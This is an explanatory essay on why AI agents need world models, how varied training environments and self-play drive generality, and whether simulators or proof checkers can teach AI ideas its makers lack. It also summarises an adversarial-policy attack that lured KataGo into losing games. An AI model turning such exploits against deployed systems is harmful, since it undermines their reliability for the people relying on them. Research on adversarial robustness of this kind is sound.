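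In the discussion below John Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), one reader objects that low entropy need not be good. If a city's streets tend to fill with garbage, a regulator can make the outcome perfectly predictable by doing nothing. Another reader replies that a "good" regulator here means one that keeps things regular, as the paper states. The mathematical physicist John Baez got stuck on the paper's notation and worked out for himself what the theorem might be. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* defends the result as neat and fairly simple, but it leaves aside what counts as a model, which is the main difficulty.

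Wentworth's repair adds a more useful kind of variety by having a later input choose which of many "games" the regulator must play. The regulator is like someone who may study a city map for an hour and take notes, but must return the map before learning where to go. Directions to the train station are enough if that is always the destination, but if it could be any address, the notes have to contain everything on the map that could affect a route. Similarly, if every difference in what the regulator could have learned about the system would change the best play in at least one game, the regulator has to keep all of that information.

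Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, so Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, doubt that the original theorem extends easily beyond its narrow setting. In their replacement theorem, an outside observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates. This covers more cases, but the model then depends partly on the observer's interpretation.

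### Reading a world model out of an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a result about models in a sense much closer to the usual one. They consider agents that accept goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". A goal with n steps has depth n. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem shows that anyone who can watch how such an agent responds to different goals can work out how its environment behaves.

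Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate 30% of the time. A researcher who has never seen the lever asks the agent to pull it 100 times and lets it choose between two goals: the gate opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. A competent agent will choose "more than 10" when r is 10 and "at most 50" when r is 50. A perfect agent switches at 30, so the researcher can infer that the lever works about 30% of the time. By repeating the procedure for every action in every state, the researcher gets a full table of probabilities, which is enough to simulate the environment.

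A less than perfect agent may switch a little early or late. If the true probability is P, the error in the researcher's estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the lever, with goals of depth 101 and a failure rate of 10%, this comes to 0.07, so the estimate must lie between 0.23 and 0.37. With goals a hundred times deeper, the maximum error falls to a tenth of that. So even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it does moderately well at deep enough goals. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If the lever worked one time in a thousand, the choices of the agent with goals of depth 101 would determine that probability only to within about five in a thousand, so the agent could know almost nothing about it.

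An agent whose goals all end after one step needs no such model. It only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be guaranteed from such an agent's choices. The length of the goals is therefore essential, since a learner could meet a huge variety of one-step tasks without ever needing to predict two steps ahead.

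The team tested the method in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The average error still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the depth of goal the agents could handle, as the theorem predicts for better agents.

The theorem shows that agents that can reach long and varied goals must have an internal model of the world, at least in environments that are finite, unchanging and fully visible to the agent. For these agents, it contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that intelligent behavior needs no internal model because the world is its own best model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that somewhat less general agents also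 contain enough information to recover a model.

The theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. The information is present in the agent's choices, but perhaps in a form that the agent never uses. The theorem shows that an agent that already copes with many goals must have a model, but not that training on many goals will produce such an agent. The model also covers only the agent's own environment, so an agent that could reach every possible goal in Pac-Man would have an excellent model of that game only.

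Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in an old one. For example, an agent can predict the weather from a barometer without knowing which affects the other, but it needs to know this if someone breaks the barometer. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.

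Neither result implies that the number of tasks matters in itself. The proof about goals needs only about n well-chosen either-or goals to recover each probability, so a few demanding tasks could require more of a learner than a million easy ones.

### Easy paths and hard paths

In a 2020 essay on environments as a bottleneck, Richard Ngo separated the question of how much better a generally intelligent system would do in an environment than a narrow one from the question of whether training would reach the general system through small improvements or get stuck at a narrow one. Under what he called the "easy paths hypothesis", many environments both reward general intelligence and lead to it in steady steps. Under the "hard paths hypothesis", such environments are rare, and researchers would need to find special features that make general intelligence easier to reach.

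Ngo thought human evolution was only weak evidence for easy paths. Humans became capable of advanced mathematics in an environment that nobody designed for that purpose, but any species able to ask how it became intelligent will find that its ancestors' environment worked, however rare such environments are. He imagined giving another species as many neurons as we have, without adding weight or using more energy, and letting it evolve for a hundred million years in its present body. He expected most species to develop cleverer ways of doing what they already do, without reaching advanced mathematics. Many animals are too solitary to need a language, and many can't handle tools. He admitted that this was a guess, and nobody can run the experiment to check it.

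The writer Gwern Branwen objected in a comment that there were already plenty of unsolved environments. He pointed out that nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good Go simulator. Researchers still struggled with the standard set of 57 Atari games and did not need more of them. GPT-3 had not finished one pass through its training text.

Ngo answered that unsolved environments show little about whether environments are a bottleneck, because they may be the wrong ones to train on. He thought the relevant question was whether a different environment would have brought much more progress. As a test, he proposed asking whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. If they wouldn't, environments would become a bottleneck at some point. He conceded that the case that they already are one was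 much weaker.

Another reader thought that GPT-3 reasoned badly because of its architecture, and that a better design trained on the same text would reason well. Ngo thought it more likely that predicting text did not require enough reasoning. Later events mostly support Ngo. The language models that learned to reason well were still transformers, and much of the improvement came from companies also training them on problems with checkable answers. But if those models had not first learned from text, they would hardly ever have found a correct answer to learn from.

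### Environments that grow harder with the learner

That last difficulty is general. A learner gets little from tasks that it always fails, and little from tasks that it always completes. A common way to train language models is to let the model try the same task several times and to strengthen whatever it did in the attempts that scored above average. If all the attempts score the same, there is nothing to strengthen. With eight attempts and a probability p of success on each, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

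1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

For p = 0.5, this is 99%. For p = 0.01 or p = 0.99, it is under 8%. So a fixed set of tasks teaches mainly while p is in the middle range, and an environment has to get harder as the learner improves if it is to keep teaching.

In self-play, a program plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent is always as strong as it is. It wins about half of its decisive games whether it is a beginner or the best player in the world. This is why AlphaZero could keep improving at chess. The rules stayed the same, but most of the difficulty came from the opponent, which improved as AlphaZero did.

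Outside two-player games, a program can set the learner's tasks. If it were rewarded only when the learner failed, it would build mazes with no exit. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoided this by training a second learner and rewarding the program by how much the second outscored the first. A maze with no exit brings no reward, because both learners fail. The program gets the most reward for mazes that the second learner can solve but the first can't yet.

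Such methods stall in several ways. The learner may have nothing left to learn from the game. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players, for example, draw every time and learn nothing from further play. Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that plays only its latest copy may switch from rock to paper, then to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor every time without getting any better. Developers often reduce this problem by having the learner also play older versions of itself.

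A learner may also never meet the situations that would expose its weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that had learned by self-play and was far stronger than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it was a poor player by ordinary standards. It often won by luring KataGo into forming a large circular group of stones, then capturing the group. KataGo had presumably almost never faced this tactic when playing copies of itself, so it had not needed to learn a defense.

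Outside games with fixed rules, there may be no reliable way to check whether a learner has succeeded. In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang, Yu and colleagues had one copy of a language model invent mathematics problems while another tried to solve them. They treated the solver's most common answer to each problem as correct. Scores on mathematics tests rose, by about 6.5 points for a model with 4 billion parameters. But as the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%. A chess program doesn't have this problem, because the rules decide who has won, however difficult the game. So this kind of self-improvement should go furthest where a computer can check the result.

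### Counting levels and tasks

Experiments can also directly control how varied an environment is. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates as many levels as needed. They trained agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels but badly on new ones, which suggests that they had memorized what to do. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

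Once there were enough levels, adding more also improved the agents' scores on the training levels. This is surprising, since a larger set is harder to memorize. Cobbe and colleagues think that varied levels act as a curriculum, because skills learned on easy levels help with hard ones. Variety closed the gap between scores on old and new levels, and after that the learner was the limit. Even with endless levels, agents were still far from perfect at several of the games, which was part of Gwern's point.

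Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied the change from memorizing to generalizing in a much cleaner setting, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. A transformer saw up to 16 examples of an input x and an output y, equal to w·x plus noise, and had to predict the next output. The team varied the number of distinct lists in training from one to about a million and tested the model on new lists.

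As a simpler example, suppose a model is trained only on tasks with a slope of 1, 2 or 3. It can learn to pick whichever of the three best fits the examples, but if the true slope is 2.4, it will answer as though the slope were 2. This strategy is ideal for the training tasks because they all have one of those three slopes. A model that instead estimates the slope from the examples does slightly worse in training but works for any slope.

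With few lists, the transformer behaved like the first kind of model. Somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ lists (about 16,000 to 33,000), it began to behave like the second kind, and its predictions on new lists came close to those of ridge regression, a standard method that is optimal when any list is possible. A learner with unlimited memory and computing power would have kept choosing among the exact training lists, however many there were. So variety made this learner more general partly because of its own limits. The new tasks also came from the same family as the old ones. The model had learned to fit straight lines, and the experiment gives no evidence that it could have fitted a curve.

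DeepMind tried variety on a far larger scale in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Its simulated 3D world, XLand, could produce new terrain, objects and games, in which players had to bring about situations such as "the purple cube is near the yellow ball". The system kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents. By the end of training, each agent in the last generation had taken 200 billion steps across 3.4 million different tasks in about 4,000 worlds. The agents then earned at least some reward on nearly all the new tasks generated for testing, and made some progress at games people had designed by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag.

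This was unusually broad competence for agents trained by trial and error. Yet every task used the same body, the same physics and the same small vocabulary of objects and relations. The agents also relied heavily on general tactics, such as trying things until the situation looked right. They were general within XLand, but no amount of training there would have taught them unrelated skills such as reading.

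### Language models in many environments

Language models start with a great deal of knowledge from text, so experiments with them instead test whether varied practice improves the abilities they already have. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments for *RLVE*. Each is a program that sets problems, checks the answers and raises the difficulty as the model improves, for instance by giving it longer lists to sort. They found that training on more of the environments consistently improved reasoning on tasks outside the training set.

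They then trained one of the strongest reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters on all 400 environments. Its average score on six reasoning tests rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training instead raised the score by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computing. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of variety, because the model had already trained for a long time on its original data and was bound to gain less from more of it. Still, the result means that the model's original tasks, not its size, had stopped it from improving.

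Some papers report that training on games improves a model's mathematics. *SPIRAL* (2025) used self-play to train a language model with 4 billion parameters on Kuhn poker, a version of poker with three cards and one round of betting. The model's results on mathematics tests improved by 8.6%, although it had practiced no mathematics. Training it to imitate 25,000 games by expert players helped less. Practicing three different games helped more than practicing one. A stronger model that had already learned to reason improved by only about 2% on average.

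Kuhn poker has six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, so only 30 different hands can occur. Nobody could learn algebra from 30 hands of poker, so the model must have learned it from text. The game must have taught it to use what it knew, for instance by working through cases one at a time or weighing probabilities against payoffs. This environment had almost no variety by Ashby's measure and still helped, which is good evidence that a game can improve reasoning but poor evidence that the environment needs to be rich.

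The game itself may not have mattered. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but gave rewards at random. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards went to correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so this training can only have brought out habits the model already had, such as working through a problem in computer code. Random rewards often did nothing for models from the Llama and OLMo families. The model in the poker experiment also belonged to the Qwen family. A gain after training in a new environment is therefore hard to interpret until researchers have repeated it on other kinds of model and compared it with the gain from a meaningless reward.

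All of these models were small. Larger ones might transfer more between tasks because they start with more knowledge, or they might gain less because they already use their knowledge well, as the weaker effect on the stronger model in *SPIRAL* would suggest.

### Will better environments speed up progress?

By 2025, AI companies were buying environments in large numbers, as Ngo's reply to Gwern would suggest. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disputes the argument that environments had so far been so bad that progress would jump once companies had good ones. Redwood accepts that better environments will matter a lot, but thinks they were already behind much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so further improvement is part of the existing trend. Steady trends in AI come from many separate advances, each of which looks like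 a turning point to the people working on it.

By Redwood's figures, a leading company that put a twentieth of its budget into environments could easily spend a billion dollars, enough for a million environments at $1,000 each. Training a model on one hard programming task might take 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to a dollar each, or $10 to $1,000 in total, so it would be reasonable to spend a similar amount on building the task.

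The most serious objection to Redwood's view is that AI systems might soon build the environments themselves, which would make the next systems better at building them, and so on. Redwood agrees that this could speed up progress but expects the effect to be gradual, because AI systems would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build excellent ones alone. It estimated that they might need about three more years to build excellent ones alone. AI has advanced quickly since then, but the argument remains unsettled because it isn't clear how much of that advance came from environments.

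Redwood's argument is about speed and does not depend on whether the resulting systems are general. A company could cover much of the economy by repeatedly listing the skills its models lack and building environments for each. Variety would be producing generality, in the sense that matters here, if later skills needed fewer environments than earlier ones, whereas models that needed as many for each new skill would be broad without being general learners. Companies could measure how many environments each new skill takes, but they publish little about what they train on.

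### A world bigger than any learner

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed think that no collection of environments will ever be complete. Javed presented their "big world hypothesis" in a 2023 talk, described in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), and the two published it in 2024. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes it, the hypothesis is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Such an agent can't store the best action for every situation, so it has to use an approximation that suits the part of the world it is in and revise it when it moves on.

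Suppose a learner can remember only one number and must predict each day's temperature, which drifts between 5 and 25 degrees over the year. If it has to keep the same number permanently, it should choose 15, and it will sometimes be wrong by 10 degrees. If it can replace the number every day with the latest reading, it will usually be close. More varied training wouldn't help a learner with a fixed number, because it has no room to store anything else.

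But a learner with room for a few more numbers could store the average, the size of the swing and the date of the warmest day, and then predict the whole year without further learning. So how much a small learner needs to keep adapting depends on how far it can compress its world. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that different models converge on the same representation of reality as they become more capable. If that is right, a model trained in enough varied simulations might learn the rules that generate the real world, and it would then need no further training there.

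Both could be partly true. A learner can hold the laws of physics because they are short, but it can't hold all the contents of the world. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that the world contains many other agents and that what goes on in their minds matters. No agent can hold a full copy of a world that includes several others as complex as itself.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, make the hypothesis precise by treating the agent as a program that runs inside its environment, as a pattern of cells could in the Game of Life. The environment is therefore always larger than the agent, however large the agent grows. They define a goal called interactivity, which rewards an agent for behavior that keeps getting more complex but that it can still learn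 to predict. They prove that the agent's size limits how much interactivity it can achieve, and show that an agent pursuing this goal does worse if it stops learning. The second result follows partly from the definition, since interactivity measures how much continued learning helps. An agent whose only goal was to keep a room at 20 degrees could stop learning quite early. In their experiments, ordinary deep networks had difficulty sustaining this kind of learning, whereas simpler linear networks did better as they got larger.

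In the interview, Sutton calls the use of artificial training data "a big mistake", because any simulation is tiny compared with the world. Javed objects to such data because people have to decide which data are good. He argues, for example, that even data from 50 different simulated universes would not teach a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, unless experts had first worked out what the data should contain.

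That claim is too strong for artificial data in general. Nobody chose the random rules of the cellular automata that prepared language models for text, and no expert told AlphaZero which games to play. The claim is more plausible for the drone, which has to learn how real echoes behave. Javed does think agents should learn from simulators, as long as they build them from their own experience. An agent can then correct its simulator when a prediction fails, whereas people have to notice and fix the errors in a simulator they built.

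## Can a simulator teach an AI more than its maker understands?

Javed's complaint about human-built simulators resembles a much older argument about machines in general. Whoever writes a simulator has to specify everything that happens in it. An AI inside observes only what follows from those specifications, so it seems able to learn only what the maker put there. Any understanding beyond the maker's would have no source.

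The first two steps of this argument are true of any simulator that takes no outside input. The third assumes that people who put something into a program also know what follows from it.

### From Lovelace to Simon

In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote in her notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She thought it could still produce results they didn't know beforehand. In a letter to Babbage, she said she wanted to include a program for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many formulas, as an example of something the engine could work out "without having been worked out by human head & hands first".

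Alan Turing replied to her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought people who said machines could never surprise anyone were assuming that a mind sees all of a fact's consequences as soon as it learns the fact. Turing also proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it, and he expected its teacher to have little idea of what was going on inside. Arthur Samuel soon wrote a checkers program that improved with practice until it played far better than he did.

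Ashby, who proved the law of requisite variety, concluded in his 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* that the machine can if its designer lets it use information from its own experience, because its design then comes partly from its environment. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* contrasts two chess programs. One follows the programmer's list of good moves, so it can't play better than the programmer. The other examines more moves than the programmer could, remembers which ones worked and decides faster, so it will soon play better than the programmer.

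Four years later, Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, compared the claim that a device can do no more than its designer to a medieval engineer's view of machines. An engineer who knew only levers and pulleys would have insisted that no machine could deliver more work than a man put in. Yet one man shoveling coal can now drive a whole factory without breaking any law of physics, because his effort only brings the coal to the furnace, and the coal supplies the rest of the energy.

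Ashby thought selection could work the same way. Someone who knows two plumbers and decides to call Green has made one bit of selection. A secretary who then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000 has made 15.6 bits. So a person who can say what would count as a solution can leave a machine to find one among far more possibilities than the person could examine.

Generating possibilities takes almost no skill. A child scribbling at random could write down cos²x + sin²x = 1, but a mathematician can reject the false variations. There are about 2⁷³ strings of that length, though, and a machine testing a billion of them per second might need 300,000 years to come across the equation. A practical selector therefore has to learn which possibilities are worth testing.

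Ashby's 1952 answer relies on the environment providing information the designer lacked. This answer doesn't seem to apply to a simulator, because the designer also wrote the environment.

Simon argued in the opening chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* that people could learn new things from a simulation, though he accepted that it is no better than the assumptions built into it and that a computer does only what its program makes it do. He gave two reasons. The first is that it can be very hard to work out what correct assumptions imply. All correct reasoning just restates its premises, he wrote, but "only God can make direct use of that fact".

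Simon's second reason applies when people know little about the underlying laws. People usually want to predict only a few properties of a system, and these often depend on very little of what happens at the level below. Engineers could build safe bridges long before anyone had a correct theory of elementary particles. A simulator can therefore leave out almost everything and still predict those properties correctly, as long as its maker has guessed correctly what to omit.

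### Making a mind and making a world

OneManyNone argues in *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* that you probably can't hand-craft a mind smarter than your own, just as novelists can't really write characters smarter than themselves. To build a mind by hand, you would have to understand the ideas you think with, and also the ideas that let you understand those. As evidence, OneManyNone points to computer vision, where researchers used to choose by hand what a program should look for, such as the number of edges pointing in each direction. Systems that learned what to look for replaced nearly all of that work.

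A machine can outperform its makers at an individual skill, so the comparison with the novelist fails there. People wrote most of the chess knowledge in IBM's Deep Blue by hand, and in 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which none of its programmers could have done. Even a novelist can make a character quicker-witted than she is, by spending a week on a reply that the character makes at once. The doubt that people can build something more capable than themselves is more plausible for general intelligence, which nobody has come close to writing by hand.

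But OneManyNone also thinks learning can produce systems smarter than their designers. A simulator's builder has to write only the world where the learning happens, and that world can be much simpler than a mind that does well in it.

### Rules that fit on a page

The rules of chess fit on a page. A programmer who had just learned them could, within a day, write a program that lists the legal moves in any position and recognizes checkmate. That program would be a complete and accurate simulator of chess, even if the programmer didn't know any good openings.

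The author could not find the good openings by checking everything, either. The programmer John Tromp has estimated the number of legal chess positions at about 5 × 10⁴⁴:

| Game | Positions | Time to visit each one once, at a billion per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | 5 millionths of a second |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | 16,000 years |
| Chess | about 5 × 10⁴⁴ | about 10²⁸ years |

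For tic-tac-toe, the maker of the simulator can know everything that follows from the rules. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, based on a 1959 lecture, the mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed out that chess and checkers were interesting only because neither had such a complete theory. In 2007, a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer supplied part of one for checkers. They found ways to ignore almost all of the positions and proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Nobody has proved what result perfect play leads to in chess.

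The rules of chess have surprised players even without any machine learning. Chess books long taught that a king and two bishops could not generally beat a king and a knight. In 1983, the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a computer to work through every position with those five pieces and found that the bishops nearly always win, although they may need up to 66 moves. This result had always followed from the rules, but chess players who knew the rules believed otherwise.

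Thompson's method can't handle a full board, so a player needs ideas that apply to positions nobody has seen before. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a neural network and a procedure for looking ahead, and it had to find such ideas itself. In 2018, they reported that it had trained on 44 million games against itself and then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 and losing 6. Including positions it considered but never played, it had examined fewer than one in 10³¹ legal positions.

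Some of what AlphaZero learned was already familiar to chess players. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that its network had developed many human chess concepts during training, although it had never seen a human game. The rules alone were therefore enough for it to learn ideas that people had taken centuries to develop.

However, winning at chess does not prove that AlphaZero has ideas people lack. It might have the same ideas as a grandmaster and simply look further ahead. One way to find out is to try to teach its ideas to grandmasters. They can't match a computer's speed, so if they improve, they must have learned something else.

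### Teaching world champions

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes teaching four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, concepts from AlphaZero. The team first had to find a concept inside the network without knowing in advance what it was.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, separated by 75 points of chess rating, preferred different moves, since something learned late in training probably explained the difference. For each position, AlphaZero's search gives the line of play it prefers and some worse lines that it rejected. Each board along a line produces a pattern of activity in the network, which is a list of numbers z. The team looked for a direction v in this space along which the preferred line always scores higher than the rejected one:

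minimize Σ|vᵢ| such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ is the activity for the preferred line and z⁻ the activity for the rejected one. Minimizing the sum leaves most entries in v at zero, which keeps the concept simple. The gap between the two scores must exceed some margin, because otherwise a v of all zeros would qualify. For concepts about preventing something, the team reversed the inequality.

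Most directions found this way will be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first required that a concept be teachable to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts shown in the paper, brief training on examples taught the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training would have. These examples also helped it much more than random positions from AlphaZero's games.

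The second filter tested for novelty. The team fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, then counted how many independent directions the network's activity covered for each set. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, even though the boards varied slightly more in the human games. The team kept a concept only if it could always reconstruct v more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters.

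Each grandmaster then worked through puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They tried one set, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried a new set based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
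| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the center. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defense of Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and come out better. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised them. The grandmaster called another idea from the same concept useful but "not natural".

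The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error is 0.12, but that breakdown implies at least 0.3. The gain is still more than luck would usually produce. A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group like the one that showed the concepts mattered for the student network. The grandmasters may have improved partly because the first set of puzzles taught them to expect strange moves, though the team thinks this is less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time.

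In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues later found a similar pattern in a different network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the center from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers might contain ideas that people lack, or might just discard information that the network no longer needs to choose a move. The study with the grandmasters is better evidence because it tested whether the unfamiliar ideas were useful.

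A program that specified only the rules of chess led a learner to ideas that were new to the best human players. These ideas follow from the rules, and they were new to the program's maker only because no one had done the computation needed to find them.

### Proofs that the checker could not find

Mathematics is a much larger world of this kind. A proof checker such as Lean contains a small program that encodes only the rules of inference. One rule lets anyone who has proved both A and "A implies B" conclude B. The program can apply this rule without information about what A and B mean. When Lean is used as a learning environment, the learner gets a statement to prove, its actions are steps in a proof, and it receives a reward when the program accepts the last step.

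Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. If there are 50 plausible steps at each point and a proof takes 20 steps, there are about 10³⁴ possible sequences, but the checker needs to examine only the 20 steps it receives. Programmers can therefore write a reliable checker for proofs they could never have found or even followed. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started from a language model and then trained using Lean, a program that checks proofs. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though it took longer than the contestants were allowed.

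AI systems have since gone well beyond contest problems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles with constraints on many pairs of variables, where the value of one variable in a pair fixes the value of the other. It states that distinguishing puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can be met from those in which almost none can is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless P equals NP. Under the same condition, it follows that for many practical problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than a standard approximation method.

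In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the proof came with a Lean certificate, and that humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 results so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found that the proof used a completely new and bizarre construction, which she called "some alien craziness". She also found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI's help to read it.

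In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, obtained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's models. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of the Lean version as 17.4 million lines. Someone reading a line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need more than eight years to finish it, but a checker can go through every line without understanding the proof.

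Some of the new results also contradicted what experts believed. The time needed to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n^ω, and Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that for decades his colleagues were extremely confident that ω is 2. OpenAI's AI proved that it is 9/4. The October release also answered a question about quantum computing that Aaronson and a colleague had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most of his field expected. These experts knew the rules of inference, and many had spent their careers working out their consequences.

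djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the wider change by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than between 1992 and 2025. One might suspect that the AI systems were mostly finding counterexamples, which a fast search can sometimes turn up without much insight. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found nearly the same share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples. A general proof has to cover every case, usually infinitely many, so no search through individual cases could have produced the rest.

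The learner's ability still limits what it can find here. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get these 372 results. The same rules of inference applied to the other 3,600 or so, many of which presumably have proofs that the model could not find.

### How much came from human text?

Unlike AlphaZero, these models were trained on an enormous amount of human mathematics, so they started with more than the rules of inference. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick of his that replaces a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. Sauer found the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he considered as far apart as possible. He called the solutions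 deeply creative and said he was stunned.

People were also making progress on some of the problems. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists heard rumors of an AI proof and hurried to publish a milestone result of their own.

This makes the proofs weaker evidence about simulators than AlphaZero is. A model that applies Sauer's trick to a problem he never considered has learned from Sauer as well as from logic. Nobody knows how far a model would get in Lean if it had never read any mathematics. The model may also have done most of its thinking in ordinary language and used Lean only to check the result, in which case it would have learned little from Lean.

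The proofs are still strong evidence against the claim that a simulator can teach an AI only what its maker understands. Nobody who could count as the maker had these proofs, whether that means the programmers of the checker or everyone who ever wrote a mathematics paper. If text could teach a model only what its writers understood, the model could not have learned from it how to prove things that all of them had failed to prove.

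Even a perfect checker relies on its users to supply the statement to be proved. Suppose someone defines a prime as a whole number divisible only by 1 and itself, and forgets to exclude 1. Under this definition, 6 is both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, so an AI could correctly prove that numbers do not have unique prime factorizations. The checker would accept the proof, because the rules of inference don't determine what people mean by "prime". An AI that had read a textbook would notice the mistake, but only because it had learned about primes somewhere else. Leech and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a formal statement matches the original problem from whether its proof is valid.

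### A reaction missing from the simulator

This kind of mistake is much harder to notice when the simulator is supposed to match the physical world. Suppose a programmer builds a simulator for choosing doses of a cancer drug. In the simulator, the body turns all of the drug into something harmless. In real patients, an enzyme that nobody has connected with the drug turns 2% of it into a toxin, and the body clears only a tenth of the toxin per day.

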